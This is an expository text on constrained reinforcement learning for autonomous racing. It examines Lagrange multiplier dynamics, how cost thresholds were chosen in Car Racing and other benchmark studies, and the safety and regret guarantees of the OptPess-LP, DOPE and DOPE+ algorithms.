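After the third update, the expected cost is about 29.4. Each further update halves the remaining gap, so λ approaches 7 and the cost approaches 25. On the second track, the same procedure would bring λ toward 14 without anyone working out that excursions were worth more there.

If the final multiplier is 7, raising the threshold from 25 to 26 would gain about 7 metres per lap. A team could use that figure to decide whether a stricter limit is worth the lost speed.

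### Oscillation and violations during training

In the worked example, the cost stays above the threshold of 25, so every policy the car drives violates the constraint, although by less each time. The multiplier grows only when the cost exceeds the threshold, so a learner that starts from λ = 0 has to leave the track too often before the penalty becomes large enough to stop it.

A larger step size reaches the threshold sooner but can overshoot it. With η = 0.4, the first update raises λ from 0 to 14, and the cost drops to 0. The next update lowers λ to 4, and the cost rises to 40. The update after that raises λ to 10, which brings the cost down to 10, and then λ returns to 4. From there, the cost alternates between 40 and 10 indefinitely. Its average equals the threshold of 25, but half the policies violate the constraint, and training could end on one whose cost is 40.

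Even a small step size can cause oscillation if the policy is slow to respond. Suppose η is 0.1 again, but after each update the policy's cost moves only a fifth of the way towards the level that the new λ would eventually produce. After three updates, λ is about 9.2, already above the correct value of 7, while the cost is still 43. λ keeps rising until the cost falls below 25, which happens after the sixth update, when λ is about 12.4. By then the penalty is far too strong, and the cost continues down to about 13 before rising again.

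The multiplier λ can overshoot because it accumulates past errors. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the threshold, and by then it may be much larger than necessary. Updating λ less often gives the policy time to adjust but prolongs the initial period of violations.

Noisy cost estimates also move the multiplier. Driver B from the previous section has rare bad laps that a small sample usually misses, so the multiplier drifts down between bad laps and jumps after each one, even though the driver has not changed.

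Starting with a large multiplier can help. In the simple example with η = 0.1, starting at λ = 12 gives costs of 0, 12.5, 18.75 and about 21.9, all within the threshold. But these figures assume that the learner already has the best policy for each multiplier, and an untrained policy will leave the track however severe the penalty is. Keeping the early laps safe therefore requires a safe starting policy as well as a large starting multiplier. Even then, the noise and delay can cause violations later.

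### A penalty that starts at the threshold

The ordinary Lagrangian also penalises steps off the track that the designer was willing to allow. At λ = 7, the learner loses 7 metres for every step off the track, including the 25 allowed ones. In Formula 1 races, by contrast, the first few offences bring no time penalty.

Under the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Penalty Guidelines* (2026), issued by motor sport's governing body, leaving the track without a justifiable reason during a race normally results in a deleted lap time and a strike. The third strike brings a black-and-white flag, which is a warning. The fourth and every later strike bring a five-second penalty. The time penalty is therefore

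5 × max(0, strikes − 3) seconds.

A rule that adds 5 seconds for each excursion after the third has a threshold of 3 and a fixed weight of 5 seconds. Suppose that running wide at one corner gains 0.3 seconds. A driver who does it on every lap of a 50-lap race gains 15 seconds but receives 235 seconds in penalties, while a driver who does it three times gains 0.9 seconds and receives no penalty. A driver who cares only about race time would stop after three excursions as long as the penalty exceeds the gain from each one, so the exact weight hardly matters above that point.

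The stewards can limit deliberate use of the allowance. The FIA's *Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) let them impose a penalty instead of a strike when a driver leaves the track intentionally or for unsportsmanlike reasons. Leaving the track and gaining a lasting advantage is a separate offence, normally penalised by ten seconds in a race.

The exceptions also show how a sporting rule can differ from a safety cost. A driver who goes off after an obvious loss of control, or to avoid a collision, does not receive a strike, which is fair because neither driver was trying to gain time. But a safety engineer would want to count the loss of control, and might well give it a higher cost than a controlled detour over the kerb. A car trained on the FIA's count alone would not be penalized for some of the most dangerous excursions.

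Leng and colleagues use the same kind of penalty with a learned weight. Their method, TraD-RL, penalises predicted cost only when it exceeds a threshold:

λ × max(0, predicted cost − d).

They call the unpenalised region a "safety dead-zone" and say that it avoids making the car unnecessarily cautious. In the lap example, it would also reduce the harm from overshooting. With an ordinary penalty, raising λ from 7 to 10.5 cuts the expected cost from 25 to 7.5. With the truncated penalty, the best policy has a cost of 25 at either value, because the penalty disappears once the cost falls to the threshold. But nothing pushes the policy below 25, so a small error in the predicted cost could put it over the threshold.

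### Thresholds on stability in TraD-RL

The two costs in TraD-RL measure the car's stability, not its position on the track. One concerns yaw rate, how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The other concerns sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. A car with a large sideslip angle is moving partly sideways and may be about to spin.

The yaw-rate limit is μg/u, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and u is the car's forward speed. With μ = 1, a car can turn at up to 28 degrees per second when travelling at 20 metres per second, and up to 14 degrees per second at 40 metres per second. The sideslip limit depends on the angle at which the rear tyres produce their greatest sideways force.

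The costs begin before the car reaches these limits. Let h be the remaining margin, such as the yaw-rate limit minus the current yaw rate. The cost is positive when h shrinks faster than αh per second, where α is a chosen constant, so the car can approach the limit quickly when the margin is large but only slowly when it is small. If α is 1 and the margin is 0.2 radians per second, the margin can shrink at a rate of up to 0.2 radians per second each second at no cost. At a rate of 0.3, the cost is 0.1 even though the car is still stable.

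Each cost has its own threshold, d, and its own multiplier. The constraints as written limit the expected cost per step, but the penalty compares d with the predicted discounted total of future costs. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost per step adds up to about 100 times its value, so the same threshold is about 100 times as strict in the penalty as in the written constraint. The paper's list of training settings includes the learning rate for the multipliers but not the thresholds.

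A car can meet both stability limits and still leave the track, for example by driving straight on at a corner with no yaw rate and very little sideslip. TraD-RL uses learned multipliers for the stability limits and the older fixed-weight method for the track limit. Its reward includes a fixed term that is 1 on the track and −2 off it, before scaling and weighting.

The method also gives the car a calculated racing line with a target speed at each point. For the first 200,000 of 250,000 training steps, the reward encourages the car to follow those speeds. After that, the target becomes the car's maximum speed, so it can learn to drive faster than the calculated speeds.

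Leng and colleagues trained the car on a simulated version of Berlin's Formula E circuit and tested it there and on one in Modena. They counted how often the car exceeded each stability limit and divided the count by the lap time. The table compares TraD-RL with the same method without stability constraints, with a standard learner that uses Lagrange multipliers (SAC-Lag), and with MPC.

| Controller | Berlin lap (s) | Berlin yaw-rate violations | Berlin sideslip violations | Modena lap (s) | Modena yaw-rate violations | Modena sideslip violations |
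|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraD-RL | 53.9 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 45.5 | 17.1 | 5.7 |
| Without stability constraints | 46.1 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 41.1 | 19.2 | 10.6 |
| SAC-Lag | 104.6 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 50.1 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| MPC | 64.2 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 56.4 | 10.5 | 1.7 |

TraD-RL lapped both tracks faster than the other published methods in the comparison. The constraints cut the rate of sideslip violations almost in half but added about eight seconds per lap in Berlin and four in Modena. Much of the speed comes from the racing line. Without it, the Berlin lap took 115 seconds.

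The yaw-rate constraint had much less effect. In Berlin, it reduced violations relative to lap time by only about 10 per cent, and the slower lap cancelled that improvement. Multiplying the rates by the lap times gives roughly 940 violations per lap with the constraints and 890 without them. On the Modena track, the totals are about 780 with the constraints and 790 without them.

Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties cannot guarantee the car stays within its limits at every step. They also average the costs over a 40-step window, which steadies training but can hide a brief violation. The yaw-rate limit is looser at low speed, so a car can satisfy it by slowing down, and they think this explains SAC-Lag's slow Berlin laps.

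In the simulator, sideways tyre force keeps rising in proportion to slip, whereas a real tyre reaches a maximum and then loses grip. A simulated car can therefore recover from some slides that would make a real one spin. The yaw-rate and sideslip limits matter most in those conditions, so the lap times and violation rates may not carry over to a real car.

### A one-tenth-scale car

In *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Racing With Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce collisions on F1TENTH, a research platform for one-tenth-scale race cars. They formulated racing as a CMDP, trained agents with two constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, and ran their controllers outside the simulator.

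They also added a shield, which limits the speed that the policy can request in order to keep the car from rolling over. In the simplest physical model, a car starts to tip when

speed² / corner radius > g × half the distance between left and right wheels / height of the centre of mass.

A small car with wheels 24 centimetres apart and a centre of mass 8 centimetres above the ground starts to tip at a sideways acceleration of 1.5g, provided its tyres grip well enough that it doesn't slide first. In a corner with a radius of one metre, it reaches this acceleration at about 3.8 metres per second. A corner with four times the radius allows twice the speed.

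A multiplier changes the policy through training and may take many laps to have an effect, while the shield's speed limit changes the command before the car carries it out. The limit is meant to prevent rollover, but a car that corners slowly enough to stay upright can still steer into the barrier, so the constrained training has to deal with that risk.

In the F1TENTH simulator, the method improved safety while remaining competitive on racing performance. Yu and colleagues then ran different agents on a real one-tenth-scale car without further training. With speed capped at 4 metres per second, the agent trained with their method completed the track without hitting the boundaries.

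That result shows that a policy trained under a constraint can work on a physical car. It does not show how much of the safety came from the constraint, because the shield and the speed cap also made a collision less likely. A successful run also does not establish a failure rate, as with the drone flights in the previous section. One could test the constraint itself by running the same car at the same maximum speed, with and without constrained training, and counting the collisions.

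## Where the threshold numbers come from in simulated car racing

With a learned multiplier, the designer doesn't have to guess a penalty but still has to choose the threshold. Studies using Car Racing, a small simulator that OpenAI released for testing learning algorithms, show how researchers have chosen it. The controller sees the car and the track from above, as an image of 96 by 96 pixels in the standard version. In two of these studies, the controller has 12 actions (steer left, right or straight, with the gas on or off and the brake on or off) and the track has 281 tiles. The car earns 1000/281 points, or about 3.56, for each new tile and loses 0.1 points at every time step. A car that crosses 267 tiles, or 95 per cent of the track, in 400 steps therefore scores about 910.

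This score has no safety cost. A car earns nothing for progress while it is off the track, but it can skid, brake hard and cut corners without penalty. Researchers who wanted a constrained problem had to add their own costs and thresholds, and they did so in very different ways between 2019 and 2024.

### Three quarters of an unconstrained driver

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* sets each of its two thresholds at 75 per cent of the level reached by a driver trained without constraints. That driver was trained with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action, and it drove well but not smoothly. One threshold limits the discounted number of steps with braking, and the other limits the discounted total of the car's distances from the lane centre.

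If the unconstrained driver's braking total were 8, the threshold would be 6. If a second training run produced a driver who braked half as much, the same rule would give a threshold of 3, even though the car and track were the same. The rule ensures that the unconstrained driver exceeds the threshold, while leaving enough braking for some other policy to get round the track.

The method learns offline, from recorded driving, and does not drive the car during training. The researchers recorded about 1,500 runs, yielding about 94,000 records. Each record holds the images before and after an action, the action, the reward and the two costs. The researchers can compute a cost from an old record, so they can add a constraint that the original driver did not know about.

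For a given pair of multipliers, the method trains a neural network, Q, to predict the long-run score of each action. The training target for each record is

reward − λ₁ × braking − λ₂ × distance + γ × (highest Q value in the next state).

The target includes the network's own predictions, so the method repeats the fitting many times, and each round carries information about later consequences one step further back. The resulting policy picks the action with the highest Q value. Nobody has driven with this policy, so the method estimates its costs from the same records, using another network. That network's target uses one cost at a time and the new policy's next action instead of the best action. The method then adjusts the multipliers and starts again.

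Each round produces one policy, which may be useless on its own, so the method keeps the policies from all rounds and returns an equal mixture of them. The car draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode. In the earlier example with a large step size, the expected cost alternated between 40 and 10. A car that picks one of those two policies with equal probability before each lap has an expected cost of 25, which is exactly the threshold. Mixtures can also achieve expected scores and costs between those of individual policies. As a result, the best score under the constraints equals the best score that the multipliers can reach, as long as some policy is strictly within the thresholds. The convergence proof relies on this equality and applies to the mixture, not to the last policy.

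Even with unlimited data, the guarantee is only approximate. The theorem as stated allows each constraint to exceed its threshold by at least twice the largest possible cost of a single step.

In the experiment, the mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds and then met both limits, with a driving score comparable to that of an agent trained without constraints. The researchers also searched a grid of fixed penalties. Only about 10 per cent of the resulting policies met both limits, and small changes in the penalties could change whether a policy met a limit.

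### A minimum amount of braking

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* reuses the driving records from the 2019 study and counts the same two quantities, but it sets minimums instead of maximums for how much the car brakes and how far it strays from the lane centre. The thresholds are 2 for braking and 4 for distance.

With the study's discount factor of 0.95, the weights of all the steps add up to 20, so a car that brakes on one step in ten has a total of about 2. Distance from the lane centre ranges from 0 to 10, so an average of 0.2 is enough to reach a total of 4. The first 60 steps carry about 95 per cent of the weight, so the car's behaviour after that hardly affects either total.

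The study examined what happens when the real car differs from the one in training. Its method plans as if, at every step, there were a small chance that the run would end in failure. The method is easy to run because a chance of 5.3 per cent has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90. The researchers trained one mixture with the ordinary factor of 0.95 and two with lower factors, then changed the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering. The two with lower factors kept to the constraints better.

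Both thresholds were set close to the levels the ordinary method reached, so that it met the braking requirement and missed the other. Setting them there makes the test sensitive, because a small change in driving can turn a pass into a failure. It also gave the ordinary method one violation by design, in a comparison that ranked methods mainly by whether they met the constraints.

The 2019 study capped the same quantities in the same simulator, so the two sets of limits cannot both describe what is dangerous for that car. They make more sense as two ways to make the constraints conflict with the reward.

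### No skids, and half an expert's speed

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) chose a cost that is closer to a loss of control. Each step in which any wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the threshold is 0. Costs cannot be negative, so the average can be zero only if the car never skids, which makes the constraint on the average a hard constraint.

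The CAP method learns a model of how the car moves and uses it to plan 12 steps ahead. It samples 1,000 action sequences, sets aside those whose predicted cost exceeds the threshold, and refines the best of the rest. A model with little training data may fail to predict a skid, so CAP adds a penalty, scaled by a weight κ, to the predicted cost where several versions of the model give different predictions. After each episode, κ changes in proportion to the actual cost minus d, much as a multiplier does, but a larger κ makes the car avoid unfamiliar situations more strongly.

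The table compares CAP with ordinary PPO, PPO plus a learned multiplier, and FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm. Reward and skids are averages over the last ten training episodes.

| Method | Training steps | Reward | Skidding steps per episode | Training episodes with a skid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 32.7 | 52.0 | 975 |
| PPO with multiplier | 1,000,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |
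| CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

CAP came close to the threshold but did not meet it, and it skidded in nearly half of its 200 training episodes. PPO with a multiplier met the threshold by standing still, possibly in part because the threshold was zero. No cost is below 0, so every skid raised the multiplier and nothing could lower it. The same is true of κ, so CAP's adaptive penalty could only increase in this task.

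Ma and colleagues also tested CAP on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose cost is its speed. They present it as an example of a task in which a robot might damage itself through over-exertion. The threshold, 152, is half the average speed of an expert trained with PPO without a constraint. They say they chose half "to ensure a meaningful cost constraint", and do not claim that damage begins above 152. CAP finished at 144.3 and exceeded the limit in fewer than two of its 100 training episodes.

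Because the robot's reward is mostly its speed, halving the speed should roughly halve the reward, and CAP's reward was 52 per cent of PPO's. The threshold also determined whether learning began safely. A robot that moves at random has a cost of 52.7, well within the limit, whereas a car that drives at random skids for about 159 steps per episode. PPO did not violate the HalfCheetah constraint in its first 100 episodes because it had not yet learned to run fast enough.

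### Thresholds that make a good test

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, used Car Racing too, and allowed the car to brake at most five times. This brings the number of thresholds, or pairs of thresholds, to five:

| Study | What it counts | Threshold | Origin of the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
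| *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* | Braking; distance from lane centre | At most 75% of the DDQN driver's level for each | Share of an unconstrained driver's level | Mixture met both |
| *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* | Braking; distance from lane centre | At least 2; at least 4 | Close to the ordinary method's levels, so that it met one and missed the other | Robust versions met the constraints under more changes to the car |
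| Ma and colleagues, Car Racing | Steps with a skid | 0 | The car should never skid | 0.4 per episode |
| Ma and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Speed | 152 | Half an unconstrained expert's speed | 144.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Uses of the brake | 5 | Chosen to encourage a smooth ride | Met, with more reward than rival methods |

Three of the five rows take their numbers from another agent's behaviour. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark. A threshold above the unconstrained driver's level would have no effect, so every algorithm would pass, and if the threshold were too low, the only way to pass might be to stand still. Setting it at a fraction of the unconstrained driver's level, such as 50 or 75 per cent, usually avoids both problems, but that fraction does not measure how much braking, skidding or speed anyone could tolerate.

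The best-known threshold in the field, a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym, is also a convention. It would allow 25 steps over a painted line or 25 steps in contact with a pedestrian, so it does not represent a tolerance for harm unless someone decides how bad one unit of cost is.

Researchers sometimes attach such a meaning afterwards. The 2019 study also tested its method on FrozenLake, a grid where falling into a hole costs 1 and ends the episode. It set d = 0.1 and described this as an acceptable probability of failure. But 0.1 was roughly 75 per cent of the cost of the policy that collected the data. If that policy had fallen into a hole in 40 per cent of episodes, the same percentage would have given a threshold of 0.3, and it is hard to see why more failures should be acceptable because the data came from a worse policy.

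Deriving a threshold from harm would also require measuring the chance that a skidding step leads to a spin and deciding how many spins to accept. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000 and a team will accept one spin per 100 laps. The threshold would then be 0.01/0.0001 = 100 skidding steps per lap. With a concrete wall beside the track, the team might accept only one spin per 10,000 laps, which would lower the threshold to 1. None of the Car Racing studies derives its threshold this way, whereas Mestres and colleagues at least started from a chosen probability of an unsafe episode.

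### Comparing algorithms at an arbitrary threshold

A researcher could argue that a benchmark does not need a realistic threshold, because every algorithm faces the same one and we can still see which performs best. Using a conventional value also prevents researchers from tuning the threshold to favour their own algorithm. Ma and colleagues, for example, tested CAP on HalfCheetah with a limit taken from earlier work.

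Their Car Racing results allow a simple test of this reply. The next table shows which of the four finished policies, with no further training, earns the most reward while meeting each of several thresholds.

| Threshold (skidding steps per episode) | Best method that meets it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PPO with multiplier (the parked car) | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | CAP | 21.7 |
| 1 | FOCOPS | 23.4 |
| 60 | PPO | 32.7 |

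Three different algorithms win as the threshold rises from 0 to 1 skidding step in an episode of 1,000. This comparison has limits, because the constrained algorithms would have learned different policies if trained with another threshold, and the gap between 21.7 and 23.4 may be noise. But it shows that the ranking at one threshold can be a poor guide to the ranking at another, even a nearby one.

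Some comparisons don't depend on the threshold. After 200,000 training steps, FOCOPS had a reward of 16.2 and a cost of 3.9, compared with 21.7 and 0.4 for CAP. CAP was better on both measures, so no threshold could reverse the order of those two policies. The reply is therefore right about results like this one, and about claims limited to the tested threshold, but it does not support a general claim that one algorithm is safer, let alone that a policy is safe enough to use.

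Reporting reward at several thresholds would show where the order changes, and the random starting budgets in *Saute RL* would make this cheaper.

### An instructor who follows a different rule

When thresholds vary this much between studies, a policy that was safe under one may violate another. Suppose a learner has to complete a lap using the brake at most five times. A race driver would be fast but might brake nine times, while a school-bus driver might brake only twice but would be slow. Both could teach the learner to keep a car on the road, but it shouldn't copy either one exactly.

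Yang and colleagues designed their method, SPACE, for such instructors. They call the instructor a baseline policy, but unlike the slow driver in the earlier sections, it may violate the constraint, in which case the baseline margin is negative. Each update has three steps:

1. Change the policy slightly to increase its reward.
2. If the result is too far from the instructor, move it to the nearest policy within an allowed distance.
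3. If the predicted cost is above d, move the policy to the nearest one that meets the constraint.

Each of the last two steps is a projection, the smallest change that satisfies a condition. The distance from the instructor is a discounted sum over an episode. Each term in the sum is 0 if the two policies choose every action with the same probability, and grows as their choices differ more.

Suppose the average number of brake uses describes a policy completely. The race driver averages 9, the learner averages 6, and the threshold is 5. The allowed distance from the race driver is 2. The reward step moves the learner to 6.5, the next step moves it to 7, the nearest point within the allowed distance, and the last step moves it to 5. If the allowed distance stayed at 2, every update would move the learner up to 7 and back to 5, because no policy could be within 2 of the race driver and also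 meet the threshold. Once the distance reaches 4, a policy that averages 5 brake uses satisfies both conditions.

SPACE therefore starts by allowing the learner only a small distance from the instructor, and increases that distance whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update. The increase is v × (cost − d)², where v is a positive constant and d is the cost threshold. With v = 0.1, a threshold of 5 and a cost of 9, the allowed distance grows by 1.6.

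The constraint comes last so that it takes priority over imitation, but the final correction can still be too small or too large. SPACE predicts the new policy's cost with a linear approximation based on the old policy. Yang and colleagues' formula for the whole update also calculates the correction from the reward step alone, ignoring the move towards the instructor. In the example, it would subtract 1.5 (the excess at 6.5) instead of 2, and the learner would finish at 5.5. Imitating the school-bus driver lowers the cost, so in that case the same omission would make the correction larger than necessary.

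In the car-racing experiment, the instructor was a policy that a standard algorithm learned from recordings of a person playing the game. It drove poorly, earning a reward of only about 5. SPACE met the limit of five brake uses and earned at least 10 per cent more reward than the best rival method, averaged over five training runs. Its policy became more like the instructor's at first and less like it later. Rival methods that gave imitation a fixed weight in the reward kept moving towards the human player's behaviour, which made their driving worse.

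Two simulated robot tasks more closely resembled the choice between the race driver and the bus driver. SPACE's reward rose faster at first with an instructor that earned more reward but violated the constraint, and faster later with an instructor whose cost was near zero. SPACE learned to satisfy the constraint in both cases. In one of the tasks, adjusting the allowed distance produced 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

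Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the allowed distance may never grow enough to include the best policy, and suggest running SPACE again with the learned policy as the new instructor. They also report that SPACE reached the cost limit at least twice as fast as the methods they compared it with, which implies that its early policies exceeded the limit. An instructor with a negative baseline margin can speed up learning, but it does not give the car a safe policy to use while it learns.

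## What theory guarantees when a safe baseline is known

Liu and colleagues prove that a car using an algorithm called OptPess-LP can learn from its own driving while every policy it uses stays within the threshold d. The algorithm requires finite sets of states and actions, a baseline policy, and that policy's expected cost c0, which must be strictly below d so that the baseline margin is positive. It does not require advance knowledge of how the car moves or of each action's reward and cost.

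For example, a coarse model of a track with ten stretches of road, five speeds, and a marker for whether the car is on or off the track has 100 states. Its nine actions combine steering (left, right or straight) with accelerating, coasting or braking. A lap has 100 steps of half a second each, and the reward per step lies between 0 and 1. The threshold is d = 10 steps off the track per lap and the baseline averages c0 = 5, so the baseline margin is 5.

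### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Before each lap, OptPess-LP goes through the records of all earlier laps. For every combination of state, action and step, it estimates the average reward, the average cost and the probability of each next state. After N visits to a combination, these estimates are usually off by no more than

β = √(Z/N),

where Z grows with the logarithm of the number of laps planned. Four times as many visits halve β. The algorithm then biases its estimates on purpose:

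optimistic reward = average reward + αβ

pessimistic cost = average cost + (1 + HS)β

Here H is the number of steps and S the number of states. The factor HS covers errors in predicting where the car goes next. Each prediction involves S probabilities, and an error in any of them can affect the cost of the rest of the lap, which may be as high as H. The constant α is larger still because of the baseline margin.

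OptPess-LP picks the policy with the highest optimistic total reward among those whose pessimistic total cost is at most d. It finds this policy with a linear program, which has about 100 × 9 × 100 = 90,000 variables on the coarse track. For a late braking point that the car has rarely tried, the algorithm adds a large bonus to the reward estimate and a large penalty to the cost estimate. The car therefore has a reason to try braking there, but can do so only if the policy's pessimistic total cost stays at or below d.

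If the estimates are within their error ranges, the pessimistic cost of a policy is never below its true cost, so any policy that passes the pessimistic test is feasible. The error ranges hold for all laps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer picks.

### When the car can leave the baseline

At the start, the car has no data, so every policy, including the baseline, has a pessimistic cost far too high to pass the test. OptPess-LP therefore runs the baseline until its pessimistic cost falls below (d + c0)/2, which is 7.5 in the example. Since the baseline's true cost is 5, the penalty for uncertainty has to shrink to about 2.5.

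The baseline's own laps are enough to achieve this. Its pessimistic cost depends only on the states and actions it uses, and each lap adds visits to those. The baseline never enters the hairpin at full throttle, so the car can leave the baseline without knowing what full throttle would do there. Suppose the total penalty after k laps is 50/√k. After 100 laps, the penalty is 5 and the pessimistic cost is 10. After 400 laps, the penalty is 2.5 and the pessimistic cost is 7.5.

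If the rule switched at 10, when the baseline first passes the test, the baseline might be the only policy that passes. Switching at 7.5 leaves the planner 2.5 steps for trying something new. The planner might follow the baseline but brake later for one corner on a small share of laps. Data from those laps shrinks the penalty on late braking, so the planner can brake late more often.

Liu and colleagues also consider a team that has a safe policy but does not know its exact cost. An upper bound on c0 is enough if it is below d, and the team can get one by driving the baseline and averaging. However, the stopping rule in their appendix appears too optimistic. With 10¹⁴ laps planned and δ at 5 per cent, it would accept the estimate after a single lap of the coarse track with five excursions, because it treats the 100 steps as independent measurements of the lap total. Applying the same statistical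 inequality to whole laps gives about 65,000 laps. The algorithm needs much longer than that on the baseline anyway, so the correction does not change the main result.

### Regret and the baseline margin

The theorem also limits regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always running the best policy that meets the constraint. The car could stay safe by always following the baseline, but if the best policy earns 80 per lap and the baseline earns 50, each lap on the baseline adds 30 to the regret.

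With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never uses a policy that violates the constraint, and its regret over K laps is at most of the order of

H³√(S³AK) / (d − c0) + H⁵S³A / min(d − c0, (d − c0)²),

where A is the number of actions. The expression leaves out constant factors and logarithms. The left-hand part grows with the square root of K, so 100 times as many laps bring only 10 times the regret, and the average loss per lap falls to a tenth. The right-hand part is fixed apart from logarithms, and includes the cost of the initial laps on the baseline.

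Both parts have the baseline margin in the denominator, partly because a smaller margin means a longer wait before the switch. In the example with a penalty of 50/√k, a margin of 5 required 400 laps. With c0 = 9, the margin is 1 and the switch comes at 9.5, so the penalty has to fall to 0.5, which takes 10,000 laps.

The margin also affects learning after the switch. Suppose the best policy has a true cost of 10 but a pessimistic cost of 30, because the car has little data on it, and the baseline has a pessimistic cost of 7.5. A random mixture of the two passes the test only if it uses the best policy on at most one lap in nine, since 7.5 + 22.5/9 = 10. Liu and colleagues want the mixture's optimistic reward to be at least as high as the best policy's true reward, because then the algorithm can lose reward only through errors in its estimates. If the best policy earns 80 per lap, its optimistic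 reward has to be 720, so that one ninth of it is 80. With a margin of 1 and a pessimistic cost of 9.5 for the baseline, the mixture can use the best policy on only one lap in 41, and the optimistic reward has to be 3,280.

This explains the size of α, which is (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/(d − c0)). On the coarse track, the reward bonus is 81 times the cost penalty when the margin d − c0 is 5, and 401 times when it is 1. A larger bonus makes the car spend longer on options that look promising only because it knows little about them.

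### Numbers for the coarse track

In the part that grows with K, H³/(d − c0) is 1,000,000/5 = 200,000 and √(S³A) is √9,000,000 = 3,000. Multiplying these by √K gives 6 × 10⁸ × √K.

A lap's reward cannot exceed 100, so the regret after K laps can never be more than 100K, even for a car that learns nothing. The theorem is informative only when it gives a smaller number. For the growing part, this requires

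6 × 10⁸ × √K < 100K, or √K > 6 × 10⁶, or K > 3.6 × 10¹³ laps.

The fixed part is 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10⁶ / 5 = 1.8 × 10¹⁶, which is below 100K only after 1.8 × 10¹⁴ laps. The sum of the two parts is below 100K after about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ laps. At 50 seconds per lap, that is about 440 million years of driving, and including the constants and logarithms would make it longer.

This is a worst-case bound, so it has to hold for every problem with 100 states and 9 actions, including ones where any action can lead to any state. On a track, a car in one stretch of road can only stay there or move to the next, and an algorithm that exploited this could learn much faster.

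OptPess-LP does not exploit it, and its penalties are set for the worst case. Liu and colleagues give the constants in the cost penalty, so we can calculate how long the algorithm would stay on the baseline. Even if the baseline passed through the same 100 combinations of state, action and step on every lap, the total penalty after k laps would be 100 × 10,001 × √(Z/k). With 10¹⁴ laps planned and δ at 5 per cent, Z is about 54, and the penalty falls to 2.5 after about 8.6 × 10¹² laps. A team with time for a million laps would drive the baseline on all of them, so the car would be safe but would never get faster.

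### Shorter waits with DOPE and DOPE+

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found the same problem when they implemented OptPess-LP, which kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, also called DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism to the reward bonus by letting the planner choose the most favourable model of the car's movements that is consistent with the data. If the data don't show whether late braking ends on the track or in the gravel, the planner may assume the track.

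Choosing a favourable model also makes the cost look lower, but DOPE's cost penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one, so the policy remains feasible. Because the planner also chooses next-state probabilities, the linear program for the coarse track grows from about 90,000 variables to about nine million.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on two small problems, averaging over 20 runs. One has three states in a circle. The other involves streaming media from a wireless base station, where the controller tries to keep a buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast service. In both problems, the baseline used only a fifth of the threshold. DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the constraint, and DOPE had much lower regret. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that allows violations during learning, learned fastest on the streaming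 problem and violated the constraint heavily.

They also varied the baseline and found that less conservative baselines led to slightly lower regret, although the bound suggests that a baseline closer to the threshold should be worse. This is probably because a baseline closer to the threshold also earns more reward, so each lap driven with it loses less, even if there are more such laps. The theorem does not account for this because it counts the maximum possible loss for every baseline lap.

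*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the penalty further with an algorithm called DOPE+. DOPE assumes that an error at any step could change the cost of the rest of the lap by as much as H. The errors cannot all have that large an effect, because the whole lap costs between 0 and H. Yu, Lee and colleagues show that the variances over a lap add up to at most 2H², while the cruder calculation allows H³. For H = 100, that is 20,000 instead of 1,000,000. This reduces the growing part of the regret bound by a factor of √H, or 10 on the coarse track.

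| | Growing part of the regret bound | Laps until it is below 100K | Bound on laps driven on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK) / (d − c0) | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK) / (d − c0) | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S√(AK) / (d − c0) | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁹ |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | H^1.5 √(SAK) | 9 × 10⁴ | |

The last row comes from a known result for learning without constraints, which applies here because a constraint may have no effect. On the hardest problems of this size, no algorithm can have a bound that becomes informative much before 90,000 laps. The remaining factor of 200 between the regret bound for DOPE+ and this limit comes partly from the baseline margin. If the margin were a fixed share of the lap length, DOPE+ would have the best possible dependence on H.

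The table makes DOPE+ look better than it would be on the coarse track. Its regret bound also has a fixed part, which is less than 100K only after 3.6 × 10¹³ laps. The cost penalty in DOPE+ includes a term of 10,000H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. For more than 10¹⁶ laps on the coarse track, this term alone would prevent any policy from passing the pessimistic test.

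In an experiment with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the constraint. With the theorem's penalty, DOPE+ could not have stopped using the baseline policy in that time, so the experiment presumably used a smaller penalty. If so, the theorem does not guarantee the lack of violations observed in the experiment.

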